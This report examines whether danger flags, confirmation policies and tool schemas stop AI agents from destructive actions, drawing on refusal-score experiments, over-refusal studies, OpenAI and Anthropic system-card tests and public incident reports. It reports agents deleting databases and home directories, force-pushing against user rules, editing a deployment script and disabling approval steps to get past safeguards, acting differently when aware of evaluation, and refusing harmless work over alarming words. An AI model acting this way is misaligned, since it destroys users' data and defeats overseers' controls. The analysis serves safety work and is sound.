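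To find out which addition was responsible, the researchers examined the models' internal states. Earlier research had found that a model's internal state shifts in a characteristic direction when it is about to refuse. The distance a request moves the state along this direction is its refusal score, and a model with good safety judgement should give harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones. The researchers took 400 harmful requests and had another model rewrite each into a harmless version. They used part of this set to find the direction and the rest to test it. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

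| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, as in a chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The request as an agent, with tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with the tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, with nonsense words in the schemas | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Most of the loss came with the schemas, and the role description and instructions had little effect. Padding a chat to the same length lowered the values only slightly, so length wasn't the main cause.

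The last two rows show the effects of a tool description's format and content separately. Converting the schema for `delete_volume` to plain text, for example, would remove the brackets, data types and markers for required fields, leaving a line such as `delete_volume(volume_id, confirm)` and a few short phrases about what the tool and its arguments do. Changing only the format in this way recovered much of the lost separation in all three models. When the researchers kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, the values hardly improved and in one case fell. Pan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to associate schemas with taking action, so that the format itself prompts them to act.

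They tested this explanation by directly changing the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the shift that the schema format causes raised the model's refusals of harmful requests from 5% to 47.5% and reduced harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the harmful calls. Subtracting it is not a practical remedy, though, because subtracting more of it mostly produced garbled output.

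For everyday use, the researchers propose a separate check before the agent acts. The same model reads the request, with the tools described in plain text, and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If so, the surrounding software blocks the tools; otherwise, the agent proceeds with the ordinary schemas. On a standard set of harmful agent tasks, four models refused 23.8% on average without the check and 70.6% with it. When the tools stayed in schema format during the check, the average refusal rate was 45.0%, so roughly half of the improvement came from asking the question separately and half from the plain text.

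GPT-5.4-mini was an exception to the average, refusing fewer harmful requests with the plain-text check (57.4%) than with the schema version (66.4%). Its overall accuracy was still higher with plain text (72.2% against 61.6%), because the schema version led it to mishandle many more harmless tasks.

These findings apply to danger flags only indirectly, because the harm in these experiments lies in what the user asks for. When a user asks an agent to free disk space and it picks the wrong volume, the request is harmless, so judging requests better would not prevent the mistake. The results still give a reason to doubt that a model will weigh a caution in a schema as carefully as the same caution in prose. Prose warnings also have limited effect, since most of the models in PropensityBench often overrode the plain-text warnings in its system prompt.

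Asking the model to confirm a destructive call just before it runs might be more useful. For example, the surrounding software could describe a proposed deletion in plain text and ask the model whether to go ahead. But the model would still lack any fact it hadn't looked up, so it could confirm the call because of the same false belief.

The check also led the agents to mishandle more of the harmless tasks, which made up half of the total. The published averages imply that the share handled correctly fell from about 98% to about 89%.

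### Alarming words and needless refusals

A warning that makes a model more cautious can also make it refuse work it should do. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in chatbots. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, a set of handwritten prompts that are safe but contain words that look unsafe, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process is a simple example of a safe prompt that uses a violent verb. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts.

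Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words contribute to refusals in eight openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters. They first took harmless prompts that one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused, and added one word that had no role in the request. The ten words with the strongest predicted effect raised refusals by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

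They also tried the reverse, on harmless prompts that models tended to refuse. In each prompt, they replaced the most alarming word with a synonym that kept the meaning. This reduced refusals in all eight models, by between 5 and 29 points, while replacing an unimportant word reduced them by 5 points at most. The largest reduction was in the largest model, so size alone doesn't seem to cure the problem. (The smallest was in a Llama model that refused only 13% of these prompts to begin with.)

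Words that don't sound dangerous can also have this effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to the examples that developers use in safety training. Harmful examples contain ordinary phrasing as well as openly harmful words, and a model can learn to refuse in response to either. The paper reports that, in the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they reject are closer to this ordinary phrasing than the ones they accept. For instance, if many training examples of sabotage mentioned deleting backups, a model might become more likely to refuse a routine request to delete an old backup.

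Toolmakers choose warning names by intuition, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this intuition is unreliable. They ranked more than 71,000 words by their effect on Qwen3.5-4B's refusals. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest, but a toolmaker is unlikely to put any of these in a parameter name. "Bomb" and "hack" ranked lower, though still well above most words. The researchers also tested six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to reassure the model, including "educational" and "professional". None of the groups reduced refusals, and the group about containment increased them. The words that did reduce refusals were ones like "poetic" and "whimsical".

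The rankings also differed from model to model. Only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models, so a name that makes one model less likely to call a tool may have little effect on another. This is consistent with PropensityBench, where similar names cut one model's use of the tool by 74% and another's by 1%.

These experiments don't prove that a name like `force_delete` would stop agents from making legitimate deletions, because the prompts were chat requests and the tested models are small by current standards. Agents may also be less prone to needless refusal than chatbots, given how rarely Llama 3.1 8B refused anything once it had tools. A toolmaker could find out fairly easily for a particular model by running the same tasks under both names, including some that call for deletion.

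Reliance on single words can also lead models to comply with harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in harmful prompts, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, although the requests still meant the same thing. A company that gives a destructive tool a harmless-sounding name, such as `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, may therefore remove a cue that some models depend on.

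## Laboratory tests of whether models stop or ask before a destructive action

A confirmation parameter prevents accidental calls only to the extent that the model checks before setting it. OpenAI tests some of this behavior and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In simple situations, the models nearly always ask first if their instructions list the actions that need approval. They do worse when they have to work out for themselves that an action is destructive.

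### Overwriting a user's work

OpenAI introduced one test in November 2025 in response to a fault in Codex, its coding agent. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the agent was working.

OpenAI also warned that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to dangerous commands, such as `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and a push with `--force`. The last three belong to Git, which developers use to track versions of their files. All four contain an option that makes the command more destructive, and `git clean` normally refuses to delete files until the caller adds `-f`. A model that destroyed a user's work with one of these commands would therefore have set a danger flag. OpenAI's scores don't show how often that happened,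 because they don't separate these commands from other ways of losing data, such as saving over a file.

To correct the fault, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour as it practises tasks. A simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI then built a test in which the model has to complete a task without overwriting user changes and data that testers have planted in the workspace.

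The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The GPT-5.6 family consists of the flagship Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Avoided destruction (April) | Avoided destruction (July) | Also completed the task (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
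| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores mostly rose until April and then fell. If we read them as shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. The testers planted the data to provoke the error, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

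Part of the fall may come from a change in the models' instructions. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without them so that they could work more independently. Those prompts, which were outside the tool, may therefore have provided some of the protection, though the scores don't measure how much. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases after its release.

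A model could avoid overwriting anything by doing very little, so the last column, which counts only runs where the model also completed the task, is probably more useful. Sol and GPT-5.5 both completed the task without damage in 44% of runs. Among the runs without damage, Sol completed the task about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. Sol seems to have done slightly more of the legitimate work and slightly more harm, roughly as one would expect from a less cautious model.

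In a second, harder test, a model works for a long time in a shared workspace and must then undo its own changes without altering the user's.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work on this one. A model that leaves other people's edits alone while building something may still erase them when asked to remove things.

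OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to revert its own changes while protecting a simulated user's work. Its score for perfect reversion was nearly three times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. The model seems mainly to have learned to finish undoing its own changes.

False beliefs probably cause some of the remaining losses. When OpenAI replayed parts of its internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5, the model acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did, although OpenAI rated nearly all the misbehaviour it found in these sessions as low in severity. An agent that mistakes existing work for its own has no reason to hesitate over `--force`, because it expects the command to delete only its own files.

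### Asking before a payment or a message

A second series of tests measures whether a model operating a computer asks the user for confirmation. The model follows a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to ask. Developers can write their own policies, and OpenAI can quickly change the one it supplies if a problem turns up.

OpenAI has published scores for seven models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family. All seven scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on financial transactions and on high-stakes communications. On a general category they scored between 0.91 and 0.94, with no clear improvement over time. Luna had the worst score for overwriting a user's work but scored 1.00 on financial transactions.

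One likely reason for this contrast is that a payment is easy to recognise. A model about to press "Buy" can match the action to the policy without investigating. To know whether saving a file will destroy someone's work, the model has to check what is in the file and who put it there. The overwriting tests may also be harder, since testers designed them to cause conflicts.

A model could also score high by always asking for confirmation. OpenAI treats this as a separate fault. In its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, it looked for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as a deceptive behaviour. But it doesn't report needless questions alongside the confirmation scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A confirmation habit, like a danger flag, is more useful if the model stops often before unwanted actions and seldom before wanted ones, and these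 scores measure only how often it stops before unwanted ones.

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service from 2024, has a more demanding rule. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent must list the details of the change and obtain an explicit yes before it alters the booking. This resembles a plan-bound confirmation, because the customer agrees to particular effects, and it could catch an agent that has picked the wrong flight.

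In τ-bench, the rule that an agent must get the customer's agreement before making a change exists only in the agent's written instructions, and the booking tool works whether or not the customer has agreed. The benchmark scores a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. An agent that makes the right change without asking can therefore pass, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent asks first.

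### The same tasks with and without a confirmation policy

For its next generation of models, OpenAI replaced its separate sections on overwriting and confirmations with a broader test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions make mistakes likely, but every task can be completed safely.

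OpenAI tested four models with and without its confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must pause and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. Each cell gives the rate of an unwanted outcome without the policy, then the rate with it.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19.7% → 7.2% | 13.5% → 5.7% | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
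| Unauthorised transaction | 33.5% → 5.3% | 24.6% → 4.6% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data leak | 15.4% → 8.5% | 9.6% → 4.6% | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 15.6% → 7.3% | 10.6% → 6.6% | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 7.3% → 2.1% | 4.7% → 0.3% | 8.1% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.4% → 0.0% | 2.4% → 0.0% | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
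| Service disruption | 0.6% → 0.6% | 0.6% → 0.3% | 0.8% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy cut the overall rate by roughly 60%. Unauthorised transactions fell by more than 80%, while data leaks and unauthorised messages fell by about a third to a half. This again suggests that models follow a rule best when they can easily tell that it applies. Leaks can be harder to recognise because sending a file to a colleague, for example, is a leak only if the colleague shouldn't have it.

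No destructive actions occurred in the tests with the policy. But they were also rare without it, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so the zeros might be based on a small number of cases. The policy made no clear difference to service disruptions.

Astra did better without the policy than any older model did with it, and the policy improved Astra's overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. An instruction to stop and ask can prevent fewer mistakes when a model is already careful, and the same may be true of a danger flag.

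The results also show that the earlier confirmation tests missed some kinds of error. Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions in those tests, but here it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% even with the policy. The earlier tests measured whether it asked for confirmation, but an agent can make other mistakes in these tasks. For instance, it might have permission to pay one supplier but pay another with a similar name.

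Of these tests, this one is closest to the experiment that would settle whether danger flags work, because it keeps the tasks the same and changes only the safeguard. But the safeguard is a policy that tells the model to check with the user. If the model obeys, the user can correct a false belief that would have led the model to fill in a `confirm` field and proceed. The policy also describes the risky actions before the work begins, whereas a flag appears only in the tool's schema or in an error message.

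The improvement therefore combines the effects of a reminder and of the user's answers. A tester could separate them by adding a third version of the tasks, in which the tools require `"confirm": true` and the model fills it in without asking anyone. Any drop in unwanted outcomes in that version would be due to the flag. Neither OpenAI's tests nor τ-bench compares the same tool with and without such a flag.

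OpenAI's comparison reports unwanted outcomes, but not how many tasks the models completed or how often they stopped to ask about something harmless. A company choosing between the two versions would want to know both.

### What models do after a refusal

Two tests in the Astra card begin just after a refusal, the same situation a model faces when a tool rejects its call for omitting a required danger flag.

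The first concerns Auto-review, a part of Codex in which a second model checks certain commands before they run. If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Each run starts just after such a refusal. The agent may end the task or look for a safer method, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in how the review is set up. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, while Astra failed in none.

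In the second test, the obstacle comes from the working environment, such as an "access denied" error or a restriction on content. Sol looked for another way to do the task, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

The tasks differ, so the gap between 5% and 64% does not measure the effect of wording alone. Still, Sol obeyed a reviewer's explicit instruction not to try again far more often than it stopped at an ordinary obstacle. The refusal that a bare flag produces probably gives a model even less reason to stop, because the message often includes the way to bypass it. However, the stakes in the second test were mostly low, and a model might be more careful with a customer database.

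An explicit prohibition had a similarly large effect in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the same OpenAI card. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade internet access. These attacks were deliberate, not accidental, but the comparison shows how much behaviour can depend on whether the limit is stated.

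In the same tests, Astra often tried to ask the user before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead without permission after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A tool that accepts the model's statement that the user has agreed would have let these actions through.

Models with enough access can also remove a safeguard instead of satisfying it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its internal coding tasks with Astra and Sol, using simulated tool responses, and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking for approval. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch, which a safeguard didn't allow. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception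 and then attempted the deployment. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, gave it access to every available action, and turned off the approval step for all of them.

Astra might also be more careful in tests than in use. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This probably doesn't explain why Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, because that difference was about as large when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such awareness.

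### Permission that no longer applies

An agent that works for days can ask for approval and still cause harm later by relying on that approval after it no longer covers what the agent is doing. OpenAI tested this for dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. In one test, something changed partway through each task, such as the user withdrawing permission. Dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 tasks, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly.

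The agents did worse when nobody told them that their permissions had changed. In a second test, each agent received a first task, then five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same workspace. Its permissions often changed between tasks, and it had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The agents never caused a severe breach, but they moderately exceeded the limits of their task in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and in 19.7% with ten. They might, for example, carry information from one task into an unrelated one. A session-wide setting such as gcx's `GCX_AUTO_APPROVE` would add to this problem, because it would keep supplying `--force` after the reason for setting it had passed.

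## Incident reports: destructive calls with and without a flag

When an agent destroys someone's data, the owner often posts an account of it, sometimes with the exact command. These accounts show what part a danger flag played on a particular occasion, but not how often flags fail. In some cases the agent set a flag that the tool required. In others the tool required none, or the user had switched off the protections. In most of the best-documented cases, the agent meant to make the call and was wrong about something else, so a bare flag either didn't help or probably wouldn't have.

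### Cases where the agent set the flag

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma's Will Madden (2026) reports that an agent given a request about one field in a database dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed at the live production database, and nothing in the tool checked for this.

Older versions of Prisma have commands that change a database to match the structure described in the code, deleting any data that no longer fits. If such a command would delete data and no one is there to answer a prompt, it stops with an error that includes the instruction "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". Madden quotes a similar message about `--force` and thinks an agent follows such instructions because it is trying to make the command succeed.

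The flag's name is a warning, since the caller has to write "accept data loss" to proceed. But those words apply equally to a test database, and the quoted messages omit the most important fact, which database the command was about to change. Madden doesn't report whether the agent mistook the live database for a development copy or never considered which one it was using.

Madden's post promotes Prisma 8, a new version without several of these commands, so Madden has a reason to present warnings as hopeless. The post also gives no figures on how often agents heed warnings. On the other hand, Madden is describing faults in Prisma's own earlier products.

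Two complaints concern a more ordinary flag, Git's `--force`. Git normally refuses a push that would discard commits on the shared server, and this flag switches off that protection. In *should always require user confirmation before git push --force*, zeroasterisk reports that the agent in Google's Gemini CLI committed and pushed a change that the user had approved. It then fixed a bug, folded the fix into the commit it had already pushed, and ran `git push --force` without being asked. Altering a pushed commit in this way makes an ordinary push fail, so the agent was probably right that it needed the flag. It could have avoided needing it by putting the fix in a second commit and pushing that normally.

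The other agent was Cursor, in a case a user described on the forum Hacker News in January 2026. The user's rules told the agent to ask permission first, but after reorganising some branches it ran `git push --force-with-lease --no-verify` without asking. The first option is a milder form of force push that overwrites the shared branch only if nobody has changed it since the agent last looked. The second skips automatic checks, which reorganising branches gives no obvious reason to do. According to *Tell HN*, the agent defended the command by saying that a force push is expected after a rebase. The user found this reasonable, and replied that this was exactly why the rule existed.

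Neither user reports lost work. Both agents may have set the flag without weighing the risk, but an agent that had weighed it carefully could have written the same commands.

*危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) retells a more damaging case from inside OpenAI, taken from the GPT-5.6 system card. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where the user had said they were, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It ended the processes running on them and forcibly removed their worktrees (working copies of a Git project). When the user objected, it stopped and admitted that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.

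Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the caller adds `--force`. If the model used Git's own command, it overrode a protection against the loss it later admitted to. Its error was to assume that it could substitute other machines, and it could have made this error even if it understood what the command did. OpenAI attributed the error to a tendency to treat actions as permitted unless the user had clearly forbidden them.

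A flag can also fail to catch a slip. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Claude gave after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac with this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three targets are folders in a project, and the last is the user's home directory, which the agent had included by accident. The agent had a plausible reason to use `-rf` on the three folders, but *rm* applies its options to every target in the command, so the flag covered the accidental deletion as well as the intended ones. GNU's protection against a stray slash didn't help because it covers only the root directory.

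The most strongly worded flag comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. While staff were trying out the model before its release, it used a feature of an internal tool in a way Anthropic calls "clearly unsupported". To do this, it had to set an environment variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`.

Whoever chose that name was writing for employees, who can lose their jobs. The model had to write out the whole prohibition to break it, so it can hardly have overlooked the warning. Anthropic lists the case among "reckless measures to complete tasks" and mentions no damage, so it isn't an accidental harmful call in the strict sense. The case shows that even an extreme warning name can fail, though not how many times the model saw the name and left the variable alone.

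In the same trial, the model shut down every process the user had running on that system because one it had launched appeared to be broken. In another case, it took aggressive action in a Git repository and destroyed a user's existing changes. These incidents occurred even though Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more consistently cautious than its predecessor in more than a hundred simulated coding scenarios, some with force pushes and hard resets.

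### Cases where the tool required no flag

In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database with `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests only a comparison. The developer had given the agent access to the production database of a personal project, hosted on Supabase, and it was repairing the database's structure on its own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the agent supplied the live database's address as the "shadow database", and Prisma then dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

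A shadow database is a scratch copy. Older versions of Prisma replay the project's whole history of changes in it to work out what the real database should look like, and they wipe it without a confirmation prompt at the start of every run. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but many hosting services don't allow this, so the caller has to supply an address. The documentation warns against giving the same address for both databases.

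According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the agent confused the production environment with a test one, though it may have made a different mistake. If it did confuse them, a confirmation would have done little to prevent the deletion, because every correct use of a shadow database also wipes a database.

Alternatively, the agent may have known that the address was live but not that Prisma would erase whatever it found there. A parameter called `--database-to-erase` could have warned it, while `--shadow-database-url` barely hints at the danger. A check on the address would guard against both mistakes. For example, the program could refuse to wipe the project's main database or any database that already contains customer records.

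People have made the same mistake. On the forum of the hosting company Railway, azarapersi describes in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* running the same command with a production address and ending up with no tables. Another customer, yura250292 (2026), reported in *Production Data Loss* that someone or something had pointed the command at a production database on 22 May. Neither customer blames an agent. The interface is dangerous for any caller who doesn't know what it does, and agents presumably call it more often and with less hesitation.

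The best-known deletion without a flag happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder and Railway, which hosted the database, have both published accounts of the incident, and they agree about the call itself but differ on much else.

Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before they go live. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's server carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the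 deletion took nine seconds.

When Jer Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. If this is right, the agent meant to delete a volume but was wrong about what the volume held, so it would very likely have filled in `confirm: true` as well.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by email or text message. An agent can look up a name and type it, so only approval by email or text message would meet that standard.

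A flag could also have made the deletion easier to detect in advance. The agent's standing instructions, as it quoted them to Crane, prohibited destructive Git commands "like push --force, hard reset, etc" unless the user requested them. A model, or a program that screens its commands, can recognise these by their options. The deletion at PocketOS was a web request with no such option, sent through a general tool for transferring data. If the request had required a field with a standard name, screening software could at least have looked for that field before the request went out.

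Railway's version is Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two companies disagree, at least in emphasis, on three matters:

| | PocketOS, about 30 hours after the deletion | Railway, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full powers | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup page didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the deleted volume | Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
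| The loss | Three months of data, with no answer on recovery | None, since Railway recovered everything |

The last difference is largely due to timing. Crane wrote while the company was running on a three-month-old backup, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* later reported that both sides said the data had been restored. The remaining harm was the disruption. On a Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

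Both accounts agree that the token could delete the volume, although Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses. Railway also concedes that its website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Until that week, there was no such period for deletions made through its API, which an agent would use.

Railway's documentation described `volumeDelete` as permanent. A Railway employee pointed this out in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The agent at PocketOS told Crane that it hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work. A required flag would have put the same warning in an error message, but that warning didn't identify the data on the volume, which was the information the agent needed.

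### Cases where the user had switched protections off

In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and databases it should have left alone. Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task, and Bruno Lemos lost a production database.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, replied that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when the user had given Codex full access and it ran without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what commands can reach) and without Auto-review's check of risky commands. The model then tried to point `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory by mistake.

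Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but this invented pair shows how such a thing could happen:

```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If both lines run in the same session, the second deletes a temporary folder. If the agent's software starts a fresh session for each command, `$HOME` is back to its usual value when the second line runs, and the line deletes the user's home directory. The second line is identical in both cases, including the `-f`, so the flag couldn't have revealed the mistake to the model or to a reviewer who saw only that line. A program that looked up the value of `$HOME` just before the deletion could have caught it.

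This explanation fits Shumer's loss but probably not Lemos's. According to 鹭羽, Lemos had asked for a small set of test data to try out an application locally. After finishing some tests, the model began deleting data without being asked. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) similarly reports that Sol had decided to run "destructive integration tests". Deleting a home directory on a laptop would not normally empty a production database, so at least two different errors seem to have occurred.

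OpenAI had already warned in its system card that the model might take destructive action instead of asking the user. According to The Decoder, the company found that telling the model to be especially persistent made this worse.

Vaughan points out that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval settings in force. This is good evidence that the protections matter, mainly because we can see how they would work. A sandbox that stops commands from changing anything outside the project folder would have saved Shumer's files whatever the model believed. The absence of reports is weaker evidence by itself, since nobody has published how many people use each mode or how much risky work they give the agent in it.

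Full access is also a danger flag, but one that the user sets. The user learns at the start that the agent could do damage, but can't know then that an hour later it will mistake a home directory for a temporary one. Techzine reports that OpenAI's Sottiaux called the behaviour undesirable even when someone deliberately runs the model without its safety mechanisms, so OpenAI did not treat the user's choice as permission for the deletions.

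Users have made similar complaints about newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, Codex user lasertiger says an incident with GPT-6 Sol cost more than $10,000.

### What incident reports can show

We can't use these cases to estimate how often flags fail, because people report losses much more often than blocked calls. If a server rejects a mistaken deletion and the agent then chooses the right volume, the user may never hear about it. None of these accounts describes a flag that stopped an agent, but we would expect that even if flags often did.

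Suppose two hosting companies both require `confirm` for deletions, and agents accidentally delete 50 volumes at each. At the first company, agents attempted 1,000 mistaken deletions and the flag stopped 950. At the second, they attempted 50 and the flag stopped none. The incident reports would look the same, because a tool that enforces its flag only runs deletions with `confirm` set. A list of disasters in which the agent always set the flag is therefore no evidence that flags are useless.

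Comparing incident reports for tools with and without a flag doesn't show whether flags prevent accidents. There might be more reports about tools with no flag because those tools are more dangerous, because more agents use them, or because toolmakers mostly put flags on commands that people rarely need. To separate these explanations, we would need to know the number of mistaken attempts on each kind of tool.

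Publicity also distorts the picture, because collections of incidents depend heavily on what the press and social media have picked up. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc, while the customer who had lost a volume eleven days earlier got a single reply on Railway's support forum. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the Supabase loss (the developer's Reddit post and two articles), so counting reports would treat one event as three.

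Summaries can also make an event sound larger. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, describes incidents that "affected users globally". OpenAI had described a handful of incidents. Both descriptions could be true.

Many losses probably never become public, since a company has little to gain from announcing that its agent deleted customer data. Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people in different companies and industries about agents that deleted production data or acted after being told not to. The published cases could therefore exaggerate how often flags fail and understate how often agents do damage.

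The agents' explanations may also be unreliable. Crane called the agent's reply a confession, and parts of it can be checked: the agent did send the request and did have a rule about destructive commands. But its claim to have "guessed" came after the event, in answer to an angry question, and a model can write a convincing account of a mistake without reporting what led to it. The agent's reasoning from before the call would be better evidence of the cause.

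Some accounts lack the technical detail needed to tell whether the tool required a flag. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code destroyed the live network, services and database while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had led the software to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff. This is clearly a false-belief error, but Fortune's account doesn't include the command.

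Routine monitoring gives a less selective sample than complaints do. Anthropic had another model examine about 10% of Claude Opus 4.6's actions during its trial, whether or not anyone had complained. This monitoring found occasional incidents like those staff had reported, but Anthropic published no rate.

Toolmakers could learn more from their own logs, which can include refused calls as well as accepted ones. When a server rejects a deletion because `confirm` is missing, the company can check what the agent did next. If the agent sent the same call again within a second, the flag achieved nothing. If it listed the volume's files and then chose another volume, the flag may well have prevented a loss that nobody would have reported.

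## What toolmakers changed after agents destroyed data

Several toolmakers no longer treat a flag from the model as enough evidence that someone wants data destroyed. Prisma, whose database commands were involved in several of the losses above, has redesigned its protections four times since early 2025. Claude Code now checks for a request from the user before it runs certain commands, and Railway delays deletions so that customers can undo them.

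### From a prompt to a separate command

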